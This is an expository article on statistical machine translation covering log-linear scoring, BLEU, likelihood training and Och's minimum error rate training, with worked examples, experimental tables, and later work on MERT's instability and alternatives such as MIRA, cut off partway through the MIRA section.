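# Log-linear models and minimum error rate training in statistical machine translation

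## From the source-channel model to a weighted sum of features, up to 2002

Statistical machine translation systems learn to translate from large collections of human translations, without hand-written grammar rules. They dominated research until neural networks displaced them in the mid-2010s. Such a system can produce an enormous number of candidate translations for any sentence. To choose one, a log-linear model computes several numbers for each candidate, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The system then picks the candidate with the highest total. In 2002, Franz Och and Hermann Ney of RWTH Aachen University in Germany proposed this way of scoring as a general framework for translation systems in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*. They set the weights by a classical statistical criterion. In *Minimum Error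 Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) instead set them by directly optimising an automatic quality score, and most of the field tuned its systems that way for about a decade.

### What the system learns and how it searches

The system is trained on parallel text, which consists of documents in two languages with their sentences paired. The proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, in English and French, were an early source. Translators don't record which word translates which, so the system has to infer it. It starts with a guess at the word-translation probabilities, uses them to estimate how often each pair of words is aligned across the corpus, recomputes the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats.

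Links between source and target words make it possible to extract longer units. Och and Ney (2004), in *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation*, accept any pair of word sequences in which no word is linked to a word outside the pair. From one German sentence about office plans, their procedure extracts "in unserer Abteilung" with "in our department", "ein neues Netzwerk" with "a new network", and a longer pair that contains both and reverses their order. Counts of such pairs become the translation model. A separate language model, which needs only target-language text, gives the probability of each word given the few words before it; a trigram model uses the previous two. The language model measures fluency and ignores the source sentence.

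The decoder is the program that searches for the highest-scoring translation. It typically builds candidates piece by piece and discards partial translations that look weak, so it can miss the highest-scoring one. It can also output an n-best list of the top candidates it found. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, give a five-entry list for the French sentence "la délégation chinoise appuiera pleinement la présidence", which includes "the chinese delegation will fully support the chair" and "the delegation of china will support the chair in full". Candidates in such a list often differ by only a word or two.

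Developers tune the weights in the scoring formula on a separate development set, traditionally around a thousand sentences with reference translations. The translation model stores long phrases from its training text, most of which will not appear in new sentences, so weights fitted on that same text would give those phrases far too much influence. Developers measure the result of tuning on a third set, the test set.

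### BLEU

Measuring the result by hand is slow and expensive. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2001, compares the system's output with one or more human reference translations by counting shared n-grams, that is, sequences of n consecutive words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the n-gram precision, the fraction of n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as a reference contains it, so an output consisting of "the the the" gains little. The four precisions enter as a geometric mean. Precision alone would favour systems that output only the few words they are sure of, and the brevity penalty BP counters this:

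BP = min{1, exp(1 − r/c)}

where c is the total length of the output and r the total length of the references. Output 10% shorter than the references loses about a tenth of its score. Papers usually multiply BLEU by 100.

Suppose the reference for the French sentence above is "the chinese delegation will fully support the presidency", with a full stop that counts as a word. The candidate ending in "the chair" matches 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 four-word sequences, which gives it a BLEU of 75. The candidate "the delegation of china will support the chair in full" shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so a factor in the product is zero and the score is zero too, although a reader might find little wrong with the translation. Such zeros are common for single sentences. BLEU avoids most of them by pooling the counts over the whole test set before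 computing the precisions. It is therefore a corpus-level score, and the BLEU of a test set is not the average of its sentences' scores, which makes it awkward to optimise.

### The source-channel rule

The older way of choosing a translation goes back to a group at IBM. In 1993 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, considered a French sentence f and asked for the English sentence e with the highest probability Pr(e | f), since that choice minimises the chance of error. Bayes' theorem gives

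Pr(e | f) = Pr(e) · Pr(f | e) / Pr(f)

The denominator is the same for every candidate e, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves the source-channel rule:

ê = argmaxₑ Pr(e) · Pr(f | e)

Pr(e) is the language model and Pr(f | e) is the translation model. The term "source-channel" comes from communication theory. The model treats the French sentence as if the writer had an English sentence in mind and a noisy channel turned it into French. Translation is then a matter of decoding a message, which is why the program that searches for the translation is called a decoder.

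Brown and colleagues modeled French given English, even though the task was to produce English given French, because their translation models were crude and spread most of their probability over strings that are not well-formed sentences in any language. An equally crude direct model would spread its probability over broken English. In the reversed direction this does no harm, because the French sentence is already given and the waste affects all English candidates alike. Under the source-channel rule, the translation model only needs to score whether the right words are in roughly the right places, while the language model scores whether the English is grammatical.

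A model of this type is generative, meaning that it assigns a probability to all the data, including the source sentence, as if describing how the data were produced. Its two components are trained separately. The language model's parameters maximise the probability of the English text, and the translation model's parameters maximise the probability of the French given the English. The two are combined only in the decoder, which multiplies their probabilities.

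Och and Ney objected that the product of the language model and the translation model is guaranteed to be the best rule only if both are the true distributions. Both were known to be poor approximations, so some other combination might translate better. The rule also offers no straightforward way to add information such as a bilingual dictionary or an idea about verb groups, because Bayes' theorem provides only the two factors.

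The remaining objection was empirical. In earlier work, the Aachen group had replaced Pr(f | e) with Pr(e | f), multiplying the language model by a translation model in the "wrong" direction. Bayes' theorem does not justify that product, yet the results were often comparable. If a rule without the justification does as well as the rule with it, the justification cannot be what makes the system work, and one might as well use whichever rule makes the search faster.

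### The log-linear model

Their alternative models Pr(e | f) directly. It starts from a set of feature functions h₁ to h_M, each of which turns a source sentence and a candidate translation into a number, and gives each one a weight λₘ:

p(e | f) = exp(Σₘ λₘ hₘ(e, f)) / Σₑ′ exp(Σₘ λₘ hₘ(e′, f))

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible translations e′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. It does not depend on the candidate under consideration, and the exponential preserves order, so the decoder can ignore both:

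ê = argmaxₑ Σₘ λₘ hₘ(e, f)

The source-channel rule is a special case. Take two features, h₁ = log Pr(e) and h₂ = log Pr(f | e), and set both weights to 1. The sum of the logs is the log of the product, and the same candidate wins as before. Nothing in the new formula requires the weights to be 1, however, and changing them can change the translation. Consider two candidates with the following log scores:

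| Candidate | Language model | Translation model | Total, weights (1, 1) | Total, weights (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −6 | −10 | −8 |
| B | −6 | −4.5 | −10.5 | −7.5 |

A is more fluent and B is more faithful. A scores higher when the weights are equal, but B scores higher when the language model's weight is halved. They tie at −9 when that weight is 0.75. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, since multiplying both by the same positive constant doesn't change it.

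A log-linear model can include any number of features, such as the number of words in the output, a second language model, or the number of dictionary entries that a sentence pair contains. Och and Ney also suggested a feature that equals 1 when source and translation have the same number of verb groups and 0 otherwise. The objection about the "wrong" translation model no longer applies, since log Pr(e | f) is as legitimate a feature as log Pr(f | e), and a system can use both. Lopez (2007), in *A Survey of Statistical Machine Translation*, noted that several later systems used both, though it was unclear whether they gained from it.

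This kind of model is discriminative: all its parameters are used to distinguish good translations of a source sentence from bad ones, and none to model how the source sentence was generated. Features may overlap or contradict each other, and they need not be probabilities. In practice, most systems kept their generative models, trained them as before, and used the log probabilities as features.

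Papineni, Salim Roukos and Todd Ward at IBM had already suggested the approach in papers of 1997 and 1998, for turning spoken-style English requests about flights into a formal database language. Their patent, *Statistical translation system with features based on phrases or groups of words*, describes a single direct model with weighted features. One feature, for example, checks for a day in the English and a "flying-on" clause in the query. The three researchers trained the model on 5,627 sentence pairs and selected about 800 features automatically from a pool of 130,000. *Maximum likelihood and discriminative training of direct translation models* (Papineni, Roukos and Ward, 1998) compares two criteria for choosing the features and weights. Och and Ney applied the approach to translation between human languages and let features also depend on the hidden alignment between the words, so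 they could use the field's existing strong alignment models. Speech recognition researchers had also long trained models discriminatively and put scaling factors on them.

### Training the weights by likelihood

The 2002 paper chose the weights that make the human reference translations as probable as possible, given their source sentences:

λ̂ = argmax Σₛ log p(eₛ | fₛ; λ)

This criterion is conditional likelihood. In the toy example, suppose B is the reference and A its only rival. The model gives B a probability of 38% with weights (1, 1), 62% with (0.5, 1), and 82% with (0, 1). Likelihood is therefore highest of the three when the language model is dropped entirely, even though B had already won at 0.5 and the output does not change. Other sentences in the development set would pull the weight back up. Still, the example shows that likelihood differs from translation quality, because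 it continues to rise as the margin widens, even after the model has chosen the right translation.

Och and Ney found the maximum with generalized iterative scaling, an algorithm Darroch and Ratcliff published in 1972. Each round compares a feature's total over the reference translations with its expected total under the current weights, which counts every candidate in proportion to its probability. The algorithm raises the feature's weight if the reference total is higher than the expected total and lowers it if the reference total is lower. The two totals are equal at the optimum.

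Computing the expected total requires a sum over every possible translation, for which no efficient method was known, so Och and Ney used an n-best list in place of the full set. Each sentence had several references, and they averaged the log probability over them. Often none of the references appeared in the list, because the decoder had pruned them or, as Neubig and Watanabe point out, could never have produced them, for instance because of an unknown word. A reference missing from the list has no probability to maximise, so Och and Ney replaced it with a pseudo-reference, the candidate in the list with the fewest word errors against any human reference.

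Likelihood is attractive because it has a single optimum. For one sentence, the objective is the reference's score minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the scores. The score is linear in the weights and the subtracted term is convex, so the difference is concave. The sum over sentences is also concave, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the maximum from any starting point. This holds for a fixed n-best list and fixed pseudo-references, and changing the list moves the maximum.

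The guarantee weakens when several derivations count as correct. A derivation is the way the decoder built a translation, and one English sentence usually has many. For example, "Support the chair" may come from one stored phrase or from two. If the objective credits all the correct derivations, the reference's score also becomes the log of a sum, and the difference of two upward-curving functions can have any shape. Suppose there is a single feature, with values of +1 and −1 for two correct derivations and 0 for one wrong candidate. The correct translation has a probability of about 67% at a weight of zero and 88% at a weight of +2 or −2. The objective therefore has a minimum at zero, and the direction in which training moves the weight depends on the starting weight. Brown and colleagues had the same difficulty with their five generative models. Because the alignments were hidden, only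 the simplest model had a unique maximum.

### The Verbmobil experiment

Och and Ney tested the method on data from Verbmobil, a German project to translate spoken conversations about appointments, travel and hotel bookings. They trained the component models on 58,073 German-English sentence pairs, set the weights on 276 development sentences and tested on 251 others. The baseline had four features, namely a trigram language model and the three parts of the Aachen translation model, each with a weight of 1. They then trained the weights and added three features one at a time, retraining after each addition.

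| System | BLEU | Subjective sentence error (%) | Information item error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, equal weights | 43.9 | 35.9 | 39.0 |
| Four features, trained weights | 49.7 | 32.5 | 34.8 |
| + word penalty | 54.1 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| + class-based language model | 55.0 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| + conventional dictionary | 55.2 | 28.8 | 30.9 |

The two error columns report human judgments. For the subjective sentence error, an examiner graded each translation between 0.0 and 1.0. The information item error is the share of items in the text that the translation did not convey correctly.

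Of the 11.3 points of BLEU, 5.8 came from the weights alone, with the models unchanged. The trained weights were far from equal, with 2.33 for the main phrase component and 0.22 for the alignment component after scaling the four to sum to 4. These results support the first objection, that multiplying imperfect models without weighting them wastes some of their information. However, the whole series, including the baseline, used the "wrong-way" translation model, so 43.9 is the score of an unweighted log-linear system, not a textbook source-channel one.

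The word penalty added another 4.4 points, a large gain for a feature that only counts output words. Each extra word lowers the probability that the language model assigns to a translation, so an uncorrected system tends to produce translations that are too short. The learned weight was positive, so the "penalty" was a bonus for each word. The two more elaborate features together added 1.1 points.

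The test set was small, the domain was narrow, and Och and Ney published no confidence intervals. But the human judgements improved at nearly every step along with BLEU, although the training optimized neither. BLEU was one of seven measures in the 2002 paper, and Och and Ney noted that the field had no generally accepted evaluation criterion. No one had yet tuned the weights to improve BLEU.

The paper ended with two open problems. The first was that complex features were hard to fit into the decoder's search. The dictionary feature, for example, could only be used to re-rank n-best lists after the search. The second was the training criterion. Och and Ney wrote that it might be promising to optimise the weights directly for the system's error rate, as researchers in speech and pattern recognition had already proposed.

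## Minimum error rate training, 2003

Likelihood training and automatic evaluation use different criteria. The decoder outputs the most probable candidate it finds, which is the right choice if the aim is to get as many sentences as possible exactly right. Under that aim, a translation that swaps in a synonym is as wrong as one that makes no sense. BLEU and the other metrics that research groups had begun to use to compare their systems give partial credit. Och, by then at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, kept the decoder's rule but searched for the weights whose translations of the development set scored best on the metric itself.

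### An objective made of steps

For a metric that counts errors sentence by sentence, the MERT objective is

λ̂ = argmin Σₛ E(rₛ, ê(fₛ; λ))

Here ê(fₛ; λ) is the candidate with the highest weighted feature sum for source sentence fₛ, rₛ is the reference, and E is the number of errors in the candidate. For BLEU, the objective to minimise is instead 1 − BLEU over the whole development set. The size of the top candidate's lead does not affect the objective. In the earlier example with candidates A and B, the weights (0.5, 1) and (0, 1) are equally good because B has the higher weighted sum under both.

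Venugopal and Vogel (2005), in *Considerations in Maximum Mutual Information and Minimum Classification Error training*, treat MERT as a case of minimum classification error, a criterion that speech researchers had used since the early 1990s. They contrast it with maximum mutual information (MMI), speech researchers' name for the likelihood criterion of 2002. MMI training uses the metric only to label a candidate as correct, whereas MERT uses it to score whatever candidate the decoder picks.

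Standard optimisers, however, cannot work with such an objective. In an invented example, a sentence has two candidate translations, and every weight is fixed except one, to which γ is added. The first candidate has two errors and scores 1 whatever γ is, while the second has no errors and scores 0.4γ. The first therefore wins when γ is below 2.5, giving two errors, and the second wins when γ is above 2.5, giving none. A gradient method uses the slope of the objective to decide which way to move, but here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump at γ = 2.5, where it doesn't exist.

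A cleverer general-purpose algorithm is unlikely to help much. *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models* (Smith and Eisner, 2006) cites a known hardness result for the simplest error count, in which each output is either right or wrong. Unless P = NP, no general polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum to within any constant factor, even with two candidates per sentence.

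Och also tried a smoothed error count, a common device in speech recognition. It replaces the winner's errors with an average over all the candidates eₛₖ in the list:

Σₛ Σₖ E(rₛ, eₛₖ) · p(eₛₖ | fₛ)^α / Σⱼ p(eₛⱼ | fₛ)^α

Each candidate counts in proportion to its model probability raised to the power α. For the invented sentence with α = 1, the smoothed count is 1.10 at γ = 2 and 0.90 at γ = 3, so the slope now points towards the better weights. With α = 10 the two values are 1.76 and 0.24, close to the true step from 2 to 0. The smoothed function can still have several local optima, and Och found that it "gives almost identical results" to the unsmoothed count in translation quality. He could do without smoothing because he could search the unsmoothed function exactly along a line.

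### The tuning loop

Running the decoder is slow, whereas re-scoring candidates that it has already produced is fast. MERT therefore alternates between the two. Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet (2009), in *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses*, call the decoding rounds the outer loop and the search for weights the inner loop. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Translate the development set with the current weights and keep an n-best list for each sentence.
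2. Merge each list with the candidates from earlier rounds.
3. Starting from the current weights, search along one direction at a time, usually by varying a single weight. Take the step that lowers the error most, and repeat until no step helps.
4. Repeat step 3 from several random starting points, since the search can stop at a local optimum, and keep the best weights.
5. Return to step 1 with those weights. Stop when decoding produces no new candidates.

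Smith and Eisner followed this procedure with all weights starting at zero, 200 candidates per sentence in each round and at most 20 rounds. Bertoldi and colleagues found that their runs converged after five or six rounds if they kept all the earlier lists. With fewer lists, convergence was slower and less stable.

The merging matters because an n-best list covers so little of what the decoder could produce. Neubig and Watanabe give the example of a first list in which every candidate is much too short, so the search may favour length so heavily that it far overshoots the best weights. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) reported a similar, large failure in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*. In a Chinese-English run with 50-best lists, BLEU on the development set fell by more than 27 points after the first round. The new weights did well on the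 50 candidates per sentence, but with those weights the decoder found other, much worse translations. Once these had joined the pool, the search could take them into account, and BLEU had recovered after the fifth round.

### The exact line search

Och's line search finds the best value along a direction exactly, without a grid. Trying a grid of values was common, but a fine grid is slow and a coarse one can miss the best range.

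Let λ be the current weights, d the direction of the search and γ the size of the step, so that the new weights are λ + γd. The score of a candidate e is then

Σₘ (λₘ + γdₘ) hₘ(e, f) = a + γb

where a = Σₘ λₘhₘ(e, f) is the score under the current weights and b = Σₘ dₘhₘ(e, f). If only one weight varies, b is the value of that weight's feature. Plotted against γ, each candidate is a straight line with intercept a and slope b, and at any γ the decoder's choice among the listed candidates is the topmost line. The topmost pieces together form the upper envelope, a chain of segments whose slopes increase from left to right. The winner changes only where two of these segments meet, so the error can change only there.

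Neubig and Watanabe illustrate the envelope with a sentence that has four candidates. The candidates' scores appear below in order of slope, with invented error counts.

| Candidate | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 − 0.8γ | 3 |
| B | 2 − 0.5γ | 1 |
| C | 1 − 0.2γ | 2 |
| D | −0.5 + 0.2γ | 4 |

For very negative γ, the line with the lowest slope is on top, so A scores highest. A and B score the same when 2.5 − 0.8γ = 2 − 0.5γ, which gives γ = 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67. B scores highest from there until it meets C at 3.33, and C scores highest until it meets D at 3.75. A and D also cross, at γ = 3, but B scores higher than both there, so the crossing does not change the winner.

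For the second sentence, take the invented one from before, whose candidates score 1 and 0.4γ and whose winner changes at 2.5. Sorting the crossings of both sentences into one sequence divides the whole line into five intervals:

| γ | Sentence 1: winner, errors | Sentence 2: winner's score, errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.67 | A, 3 | 1, 2 | 5 |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | B, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
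| 2.5 to 3.33 | B, 1 | 0.4γ, 0 | 1 |
| 3.33 to 3.75 | C, 2 | 0.4γ, 0 | 2 |
| above 3.75 | D, 4 | 0.4γ, 0 | 4 |

The current weights correspond to γ = 0 and give five errors. Any step between 2.5 and 3.33 reduces the total to one, and no other value of γ does as well. A grid search over γ = 0, 2 and 4 would give totals of 5, 3 and 4, so its best result would be three errors. All values inside an interval give the same total, so an implementation needs a rule for choosing one. Dyer (2013), in *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring*, credits Macherey and colleagues with the advice to take the midpoint, which is about 2.92 in this example.

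The same procedure works for a thousand sentences with hundreds of candidates each. For each sentence, the program sorts the lines by slope and adds them one at a time, discarding any line that never reaches the top. Sorting is the slowest step, so the time for K candidates grows as K log K, and the envelope has at most K segments. Dyer points out that the program never needs the error counts of the discarded candidates, since no step along that direction can give them the highest score. The program stores the change in the error at each remaining crossing, then merges the crossings of all the sentences and adds up the changes from left to right.

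This gives the best point on one line, but the best combination of weights may lie off every line the program searches. A search that varies one weight at a time can miss an improvement that requires changing two weights together. Smith and Eisner note that a linear programming method Papineni proposed in 1999 could also search along diagonal lines.

### Adding up counts for BLEU

Unlike the errors of the two sentences in the worked example, BLEU scores do not add up across sentences, because BLEU pools its counts over the whole set. Suppose the rest of a development set has 100 matching four-word sequences out of 1,000. For the remaining sentence, candidate X matches 4 of its 6 sequences and candidate Y matches 5 of its 10. X has the higher sentence-level precision, 67% against 50%, but the precision for the whole set is 104/1,006, or 10.34%, with X and 105/1,010, or 10.40%, with Y. A program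 that summed sentence-level precisions would therefore pick X, even though Y gives the higher precision for the whole set.

The counts used to compute BLEU can be summed across sentences. For every candidate on the envelope, the program stores the number of matching n-grams and the total number of n-grams for each length from one to four, along with the reference length. At each crossing, it subtracts the old top candidate's counts from the running totals and adds the new one's. It then computes BLEU once per interval from the totals. Dyer notes that nearly every translation metric in use can be computed from summed counts, so a developer can change the metric without changing the search.

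Corpus-level BLEU is harder to use in likelihood training, because the best pseudo-reference for one sentence depends on those chosen for all the others. Venugopal and Vogel had to choose them with a greedy search, which swaps one candidate at a time until no swap raises the score.

### The Chinese-English experiment

Och tested the method on Chinese news text from the 2002 evaluation of TIDES, a US Department of Defense research programme. He used the small-data track, with about 5,000 sentence pairs for training, and tested on 878 sentences. He tuned the same system to different criteria and scored each result on BLEU, NIST and two error rates. Multi-reference word error rate counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the closest reference. Position-independent error rate ignores word order. NIST resembles BLEU but gives more credit to informative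 n-grams, which tend to be rarer. Better translations score higher on BLEU and NIST and lower on the error rates.

| Tuned to | Word error (%) | Position-independent error (%) | BLEU | NIST | Words in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (MMI) | 68.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 5.76 | 21,933 |
| Word error | 68.3 | 50.2 | 13.5 | 6.28 | 22,914 |
| Position-independent error | 70.2 | 49.8 | 15.2 | 6.71 | 24,399 |
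| BLEU | 76.1 | 53.2 | 17.2 | 6.66 | 28,002 |
| NIST | 73.3 | 51.5 | 16.4 | 6.80 | 26,602 |
| *95% confidence interval* | *±2.7* | *±1.9* | *±0.8* | *±0.12* | |

The interval shown for each column is the widest that occurred in it. Compared with likelihood training, tuning to BLEU raised BLEU by 5.9 points but also raised the word error rate by 8.1 points. Both increases are well outside the intervals and too large for chance to explain. For three of the four metrics, the system tuned to that metric scored best. The exception was word error rate, where likelihood training was better by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. Zens, Hasan and Ney (2007), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Criteria for Statistical Machine Translation*, point out that the likelihood criterion was biased toward low word error because its pseudo-references were the candidates with the fewest word errors.

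Much of the difference between the systems comes from the length of their output. The references averaged 26,489 words. The likelihood-trained system's output was 17% shorter, and the BLEU-tuned system's was 6% longer. Omitting an uncertain word adds one word error, and including a wrong word adds at least one. Word error therefore favours short output, which BLEU penalises. If the brevity penalty is calculated from the average reference length, it reduced the likelihood-trained system's BLEU score by about 19%, from what would have been about 13.9. On that estimate, the remaining 3.3 points of the gain came from better n-gram precision. That share could be larger, since BLEU usually uses the reference closest in length to the output, which makes the penalty smaller.

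Tuning to position-independent error looks like a good compromise in the table. It raised BLEU by 3.9 points over likelihood training, and the rise in word error was within the confidence interval. The systems tuned to BLEU and NIST scored closer to each other than to the rest, and each did slightly better on its own metric. Smoothing the error count made no real difference. Tuning to word error gave a BLEU of 13.2 with the smoothed count and 13.5 with the unsmoothed count, and tuning to position-independent error gave 15.2 with both. Och thought this might be because the system had few weights, which left little room for overfitting.

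The table shows that MERT improves the metric it optimises when tested on new sentences. Unlike the Verbmobil experiment, this one included no human judgments, so the results don't show whether a reader would have preferred the BLEU-tuned system's 28,002 words to the likelihood-trained system's 21,933.

### Adoption

Other groups confirmed the advantage over likelihood training, although its size varied. Smith and Eisner tuned eight weights on 200 sentences per language pair and tested on 2,000. MERT scored 10.3 BLEU against 5.0 for likelihood training on Finnish-English, 20.9 against 7.4 on German-English, and 26.2 against 5.3 on French-English. A French-English system that scores 5.3 has failed, so the last gap exaggerates what MERT adds to a working system. Zens and colleagues made a comparison that is fairer to likelihood training, because they chose the pseudo-references by BLEU, which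 removed the bias towards word error. With the usual decision rule, MERT still led on two Chinese-English test sets, by 16.7 to 14.8 and by 22.2 to 18.9. Zens and colleagues already called MERT the state of the art.

The method was also easy to add to an existing system. The inner loop uses only the candidates, their feature values and the references, so it works with any decoder that can output an n-best list. Moses, an open-source translation toolkit that Philipp Koehn and colleagues released in 2007, included an implementation, so research groups could tune a system without writing their own. That first version was a collection of scripts in several programming languages, tied closely to BLEU. At a workshop in Berlin in 2008, developers decided to replace it with a separate program that would accept other metrics and search methods. Describing the new program, Bertoldi and colleagues called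 MERT the "standard solution" for setting the weights.

Neubig and Watanabe counted the tuning methods used by systems entered in the Workshop on Machine Translation's annual shared task, the field's main public comparison. MERT's share was 80% in 2011, 79% in 2012, 68% in 2013 and 63% in 2014, when it was still the most common method.

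## Instability and rival tuners, 2004 to 2016

As MERT became the standard way to set the weights, users found its results erratic. A small change to a system, or even a different random seed, could move the final BLEU score by a point or more. Some researchers repaired the method. Others stopped optimising BLEU directly and looked for an objective that ordinary learning algorithms could optimise, partly because they wanted to use far more features than MERT could handle.

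### Where MERT goes wrong

Random restarts are meant to keep MERT's search from stopping at a poor local optimum. In *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training*, Galley and Quirk (2011) tested them against a slower search that always finds the best weights for a fixed set of n-best lists. On a system with 13 features, the ordinary search missed the best weights about 15% of the time when the development set was a single sentence. With four sentences, it missed them 90% of the time, despite 20 random starting points.

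Even a perfect search would work from n-best lists, which can misrepresent what the decoder will do. Foster and Kuhn (2009), in *Stabilizing Minimum Error Rate Training*, point out that merging the lists corrects only one kind of mistake, where weights do well on the lists but badly in the decoder. Nothing leads the search to try weights that look bad on the lists but would do well in the decoder. In one of their runs, the search reached a promising region in the seventh round and then settled somewhere worse, although BLEU on the lists kept rising.

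MERT also has no protection against overfitting, where gains on the development set do not carry over to new sentences. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the objective, so that only very helpful features get them. This does not work for MERT, as Cherry and Foster explain in *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation* (2012), because BLEU depends only on how the candidates rank. Dividing every weight by 1,000 leaves the translations unchanged but almost eliminates the penalty. Och wrote in 2003 that he expected serious overfitting if the method had to set many more parameters.

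Finally, each added feature is another direction to search, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of features. The results also get worse. In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May (2011) created synthetic data with known correct weights, using 500 sentences, 100 candidates for each, and between 10 and 1,000 features. As the number of features rose, MERT's weights quickly stopped resembling the correct ones. This was an easy test because the score to be optimised was a weighted sum of the features, unlike BLEU.

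### Random seeds and false improvements

Foster and Kuhn measured the instability by tuning the same Chinese-English systems ten times, changing only the random seed for the starting points. One system had 5 features and the other had 20. They tuned on two development sets of about 1,500 and 2,100 sentences, and tested on sets from the 2004 and 2006 evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute.

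| Features | Development set | 2004 test: mean BLEU | 2004 test: best minus worst | 2006 test: mean BLEU | 2006 test: best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 31.17 | 1.09 | 26.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 | 31.44 | 0.22 | 27.38 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1 | 33.03 | 1.09 | 29.22 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 2 | 33.37 | 1.49 | 29.61 | 2.14 |

On these data, a difference as small as 0.35 can be significant under a standard test, which resamples the test sentences many times and checks whether one system consistently scores higher. The test accounts for chance in the choice of sentences but not in the tuning, because it holds the weights fixed.

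A single run per system can therefore produce a false improvement. Suppose a researcher adds a useless feature to a system whose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly the average for the 20-feature system above, and tunes the old and new versions once each. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the new version will beat the old one by more than 0.35 points about 31% of the time, and by more than a full point about 8% of the time. Averaging three runs of each version would reduce the chance of a false gain above one point to less than 1%, but the chance of one above 0.35 points would still be about 20%.

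Some of the variation came from runs that failed to find good weights for the development set. The best and worst runs of the 20-feature system differed by 0.87 points on one development set and 1.31 on the other. Overfitting accounted for some of the rest. With the first development set, the correlation between development and test scores was only 0.18 for one test set and −0.27 for the other, while the two test sets' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. This suggests that some weights were better for new text in general, but that the development score was a poor guide to which ones. With the second development set, the correlations between development and test scores were higher, at 0.55 and 0.73. Ten runs are too few to estimate any of these figures precisely, but Foster and Kuhn saw many cases in which a higher development score went with a lower test score.

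Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, repeated the tuning far more often. For Chinese-English and German-English, they compared a baseline system with a version that earlier research suggested was better. They tuned each Chinese-English system 300 times and each German-English system 50 times. On the test set, the better Chinese-English system averaged 49.9 BLEU, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the baseline averaged 48.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the development set the standard deviations were only 0.1 and 0.2, another sign that runs with similar scores in tuning can differ on new text.

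Both pairs of systems had a real average difference, so this experiment shows that luck can hide or inflate a gain, not that it can create one. When Clark and colleagues paired a lucky run of the Chinese-English baseline with an unlucky run of the better system, the p-value was 0.25, which most researchers would report as no improvement. The opposite pairing gave 0.0003. With five runs of each system, the p-value nearly always fell below 0.05. For German-English, where the gain was only 0.2 points, the p-value could still be 0.33 even with 50 runs. Repeated tuning doesn't remove the uncertainty from using one limited test set.

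Clark and colleagues advised researchers to tune and test each system at least three times, and more often when they expect a subtle effect. They recommended using the run with the median score when examining translations by hand, preferably choosing it on one test set and reading its output on another. They also suspected that researchers trusted only gains of more than one BLEU point partly because they tacitly recognized that smaller gains often failed to replicate.

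### Repairs

The easiest fixes changed the starting points. Robert Moore and Chris Quirk found in 2008 that random walks from earlier optima gave better starting points than uniform random draws. Foster and Kuhn drew new random points in every round, restarted from the best weights of all earlier rounds, and favoured weights unlike those the decoder had already tried. Together these changes raised the 20-feature system's mean test scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points and narrowed the spread between runs for the second development set but not the first.

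Daniel Cer and colleagues (2008) tried to compensate for the lack of regularisation by smoothing the error across neighbouring intervals of constant error along a search line, since a narrow interval with few errors between two bad ones may be an accident of the development set. This improved scores on the development set and two test sets. Foster and Kuhn tried a related idea, averaging BLEU over ten slightly altered copies of each set of weights, and found no benefit, although they applied it at a different point in the procedure.

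Lattices address the poor coverage of n-best lists. A lattice is a graph whose arcs carry phrases, and every path through it is a candidate translation. Twenty successive choices between two phrases need only 40 arcs but encode more than a million candidates. Macherey and colleagues showed how to run the MERT line search on all the candidates in a lattice at once. At each point in the graph, the program keeps only the partial translations that score highest for some step size, then extends them along the next arcs. The discarded ones could never score highest later, because any continuation adds the same amount to their scores as to their rivals'. The number of candidates that can score highest is therefore at most the number of arcs.

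The lattices used in lattice MERT held as many candidates as an n-best list of more than 2 × 10²⁷ entries. Lattice MERT converged in 5 rounds, compared with 25 for the n-best version, and scored 0.6 to 2.5 points higher on unseen test sets in three translation directions. Only Arabic-English also improved clearly on the development data, so most of the benefit came from weights that generalized better.

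Galley and Quirk's exact search addresses the problem of local optima. It uses linear programming to check whether any single set of weights could make the model choose a given combination of candidates, one per sentence, and tries the combinations in order of increasing error. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences, so Galley and Quirk used an approximation for realistic development sets. Tuned on 1,024 sentences, the approximate version scored 17.08 on the test set, against 16.91 for ordinary MERT. This modest gain required much more computation. It suggests that local optima do less harm on large development sets than the four-sentence experiment might imply, although the approximation may also have missed better weights.

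### MIRA

MIRA, the margin infused relaxed algorithm, could handle thousands of features, which none of these repairs let MERT do. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer developed it for classification, Taro Watanabe and colleagues applied it to translation in 2007, and David Chiang and colleagues refined it in 2008. It works through the development set one sentence at a time, comparing a good candidate translation with a bad one and changing the weights just enough that the good one scores higher by a required margin.

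The candidate with the highest BLEU is often a poor choice for the good one, because the model may score it so low that only a drastic change in the weights would bring it to the top. Chiang's version instead chooses

e⁺ = argmaxₑ [λ·h(e) + B(e)]

e⁻ = argmaxₑ [λ·h(e) − B(e)]

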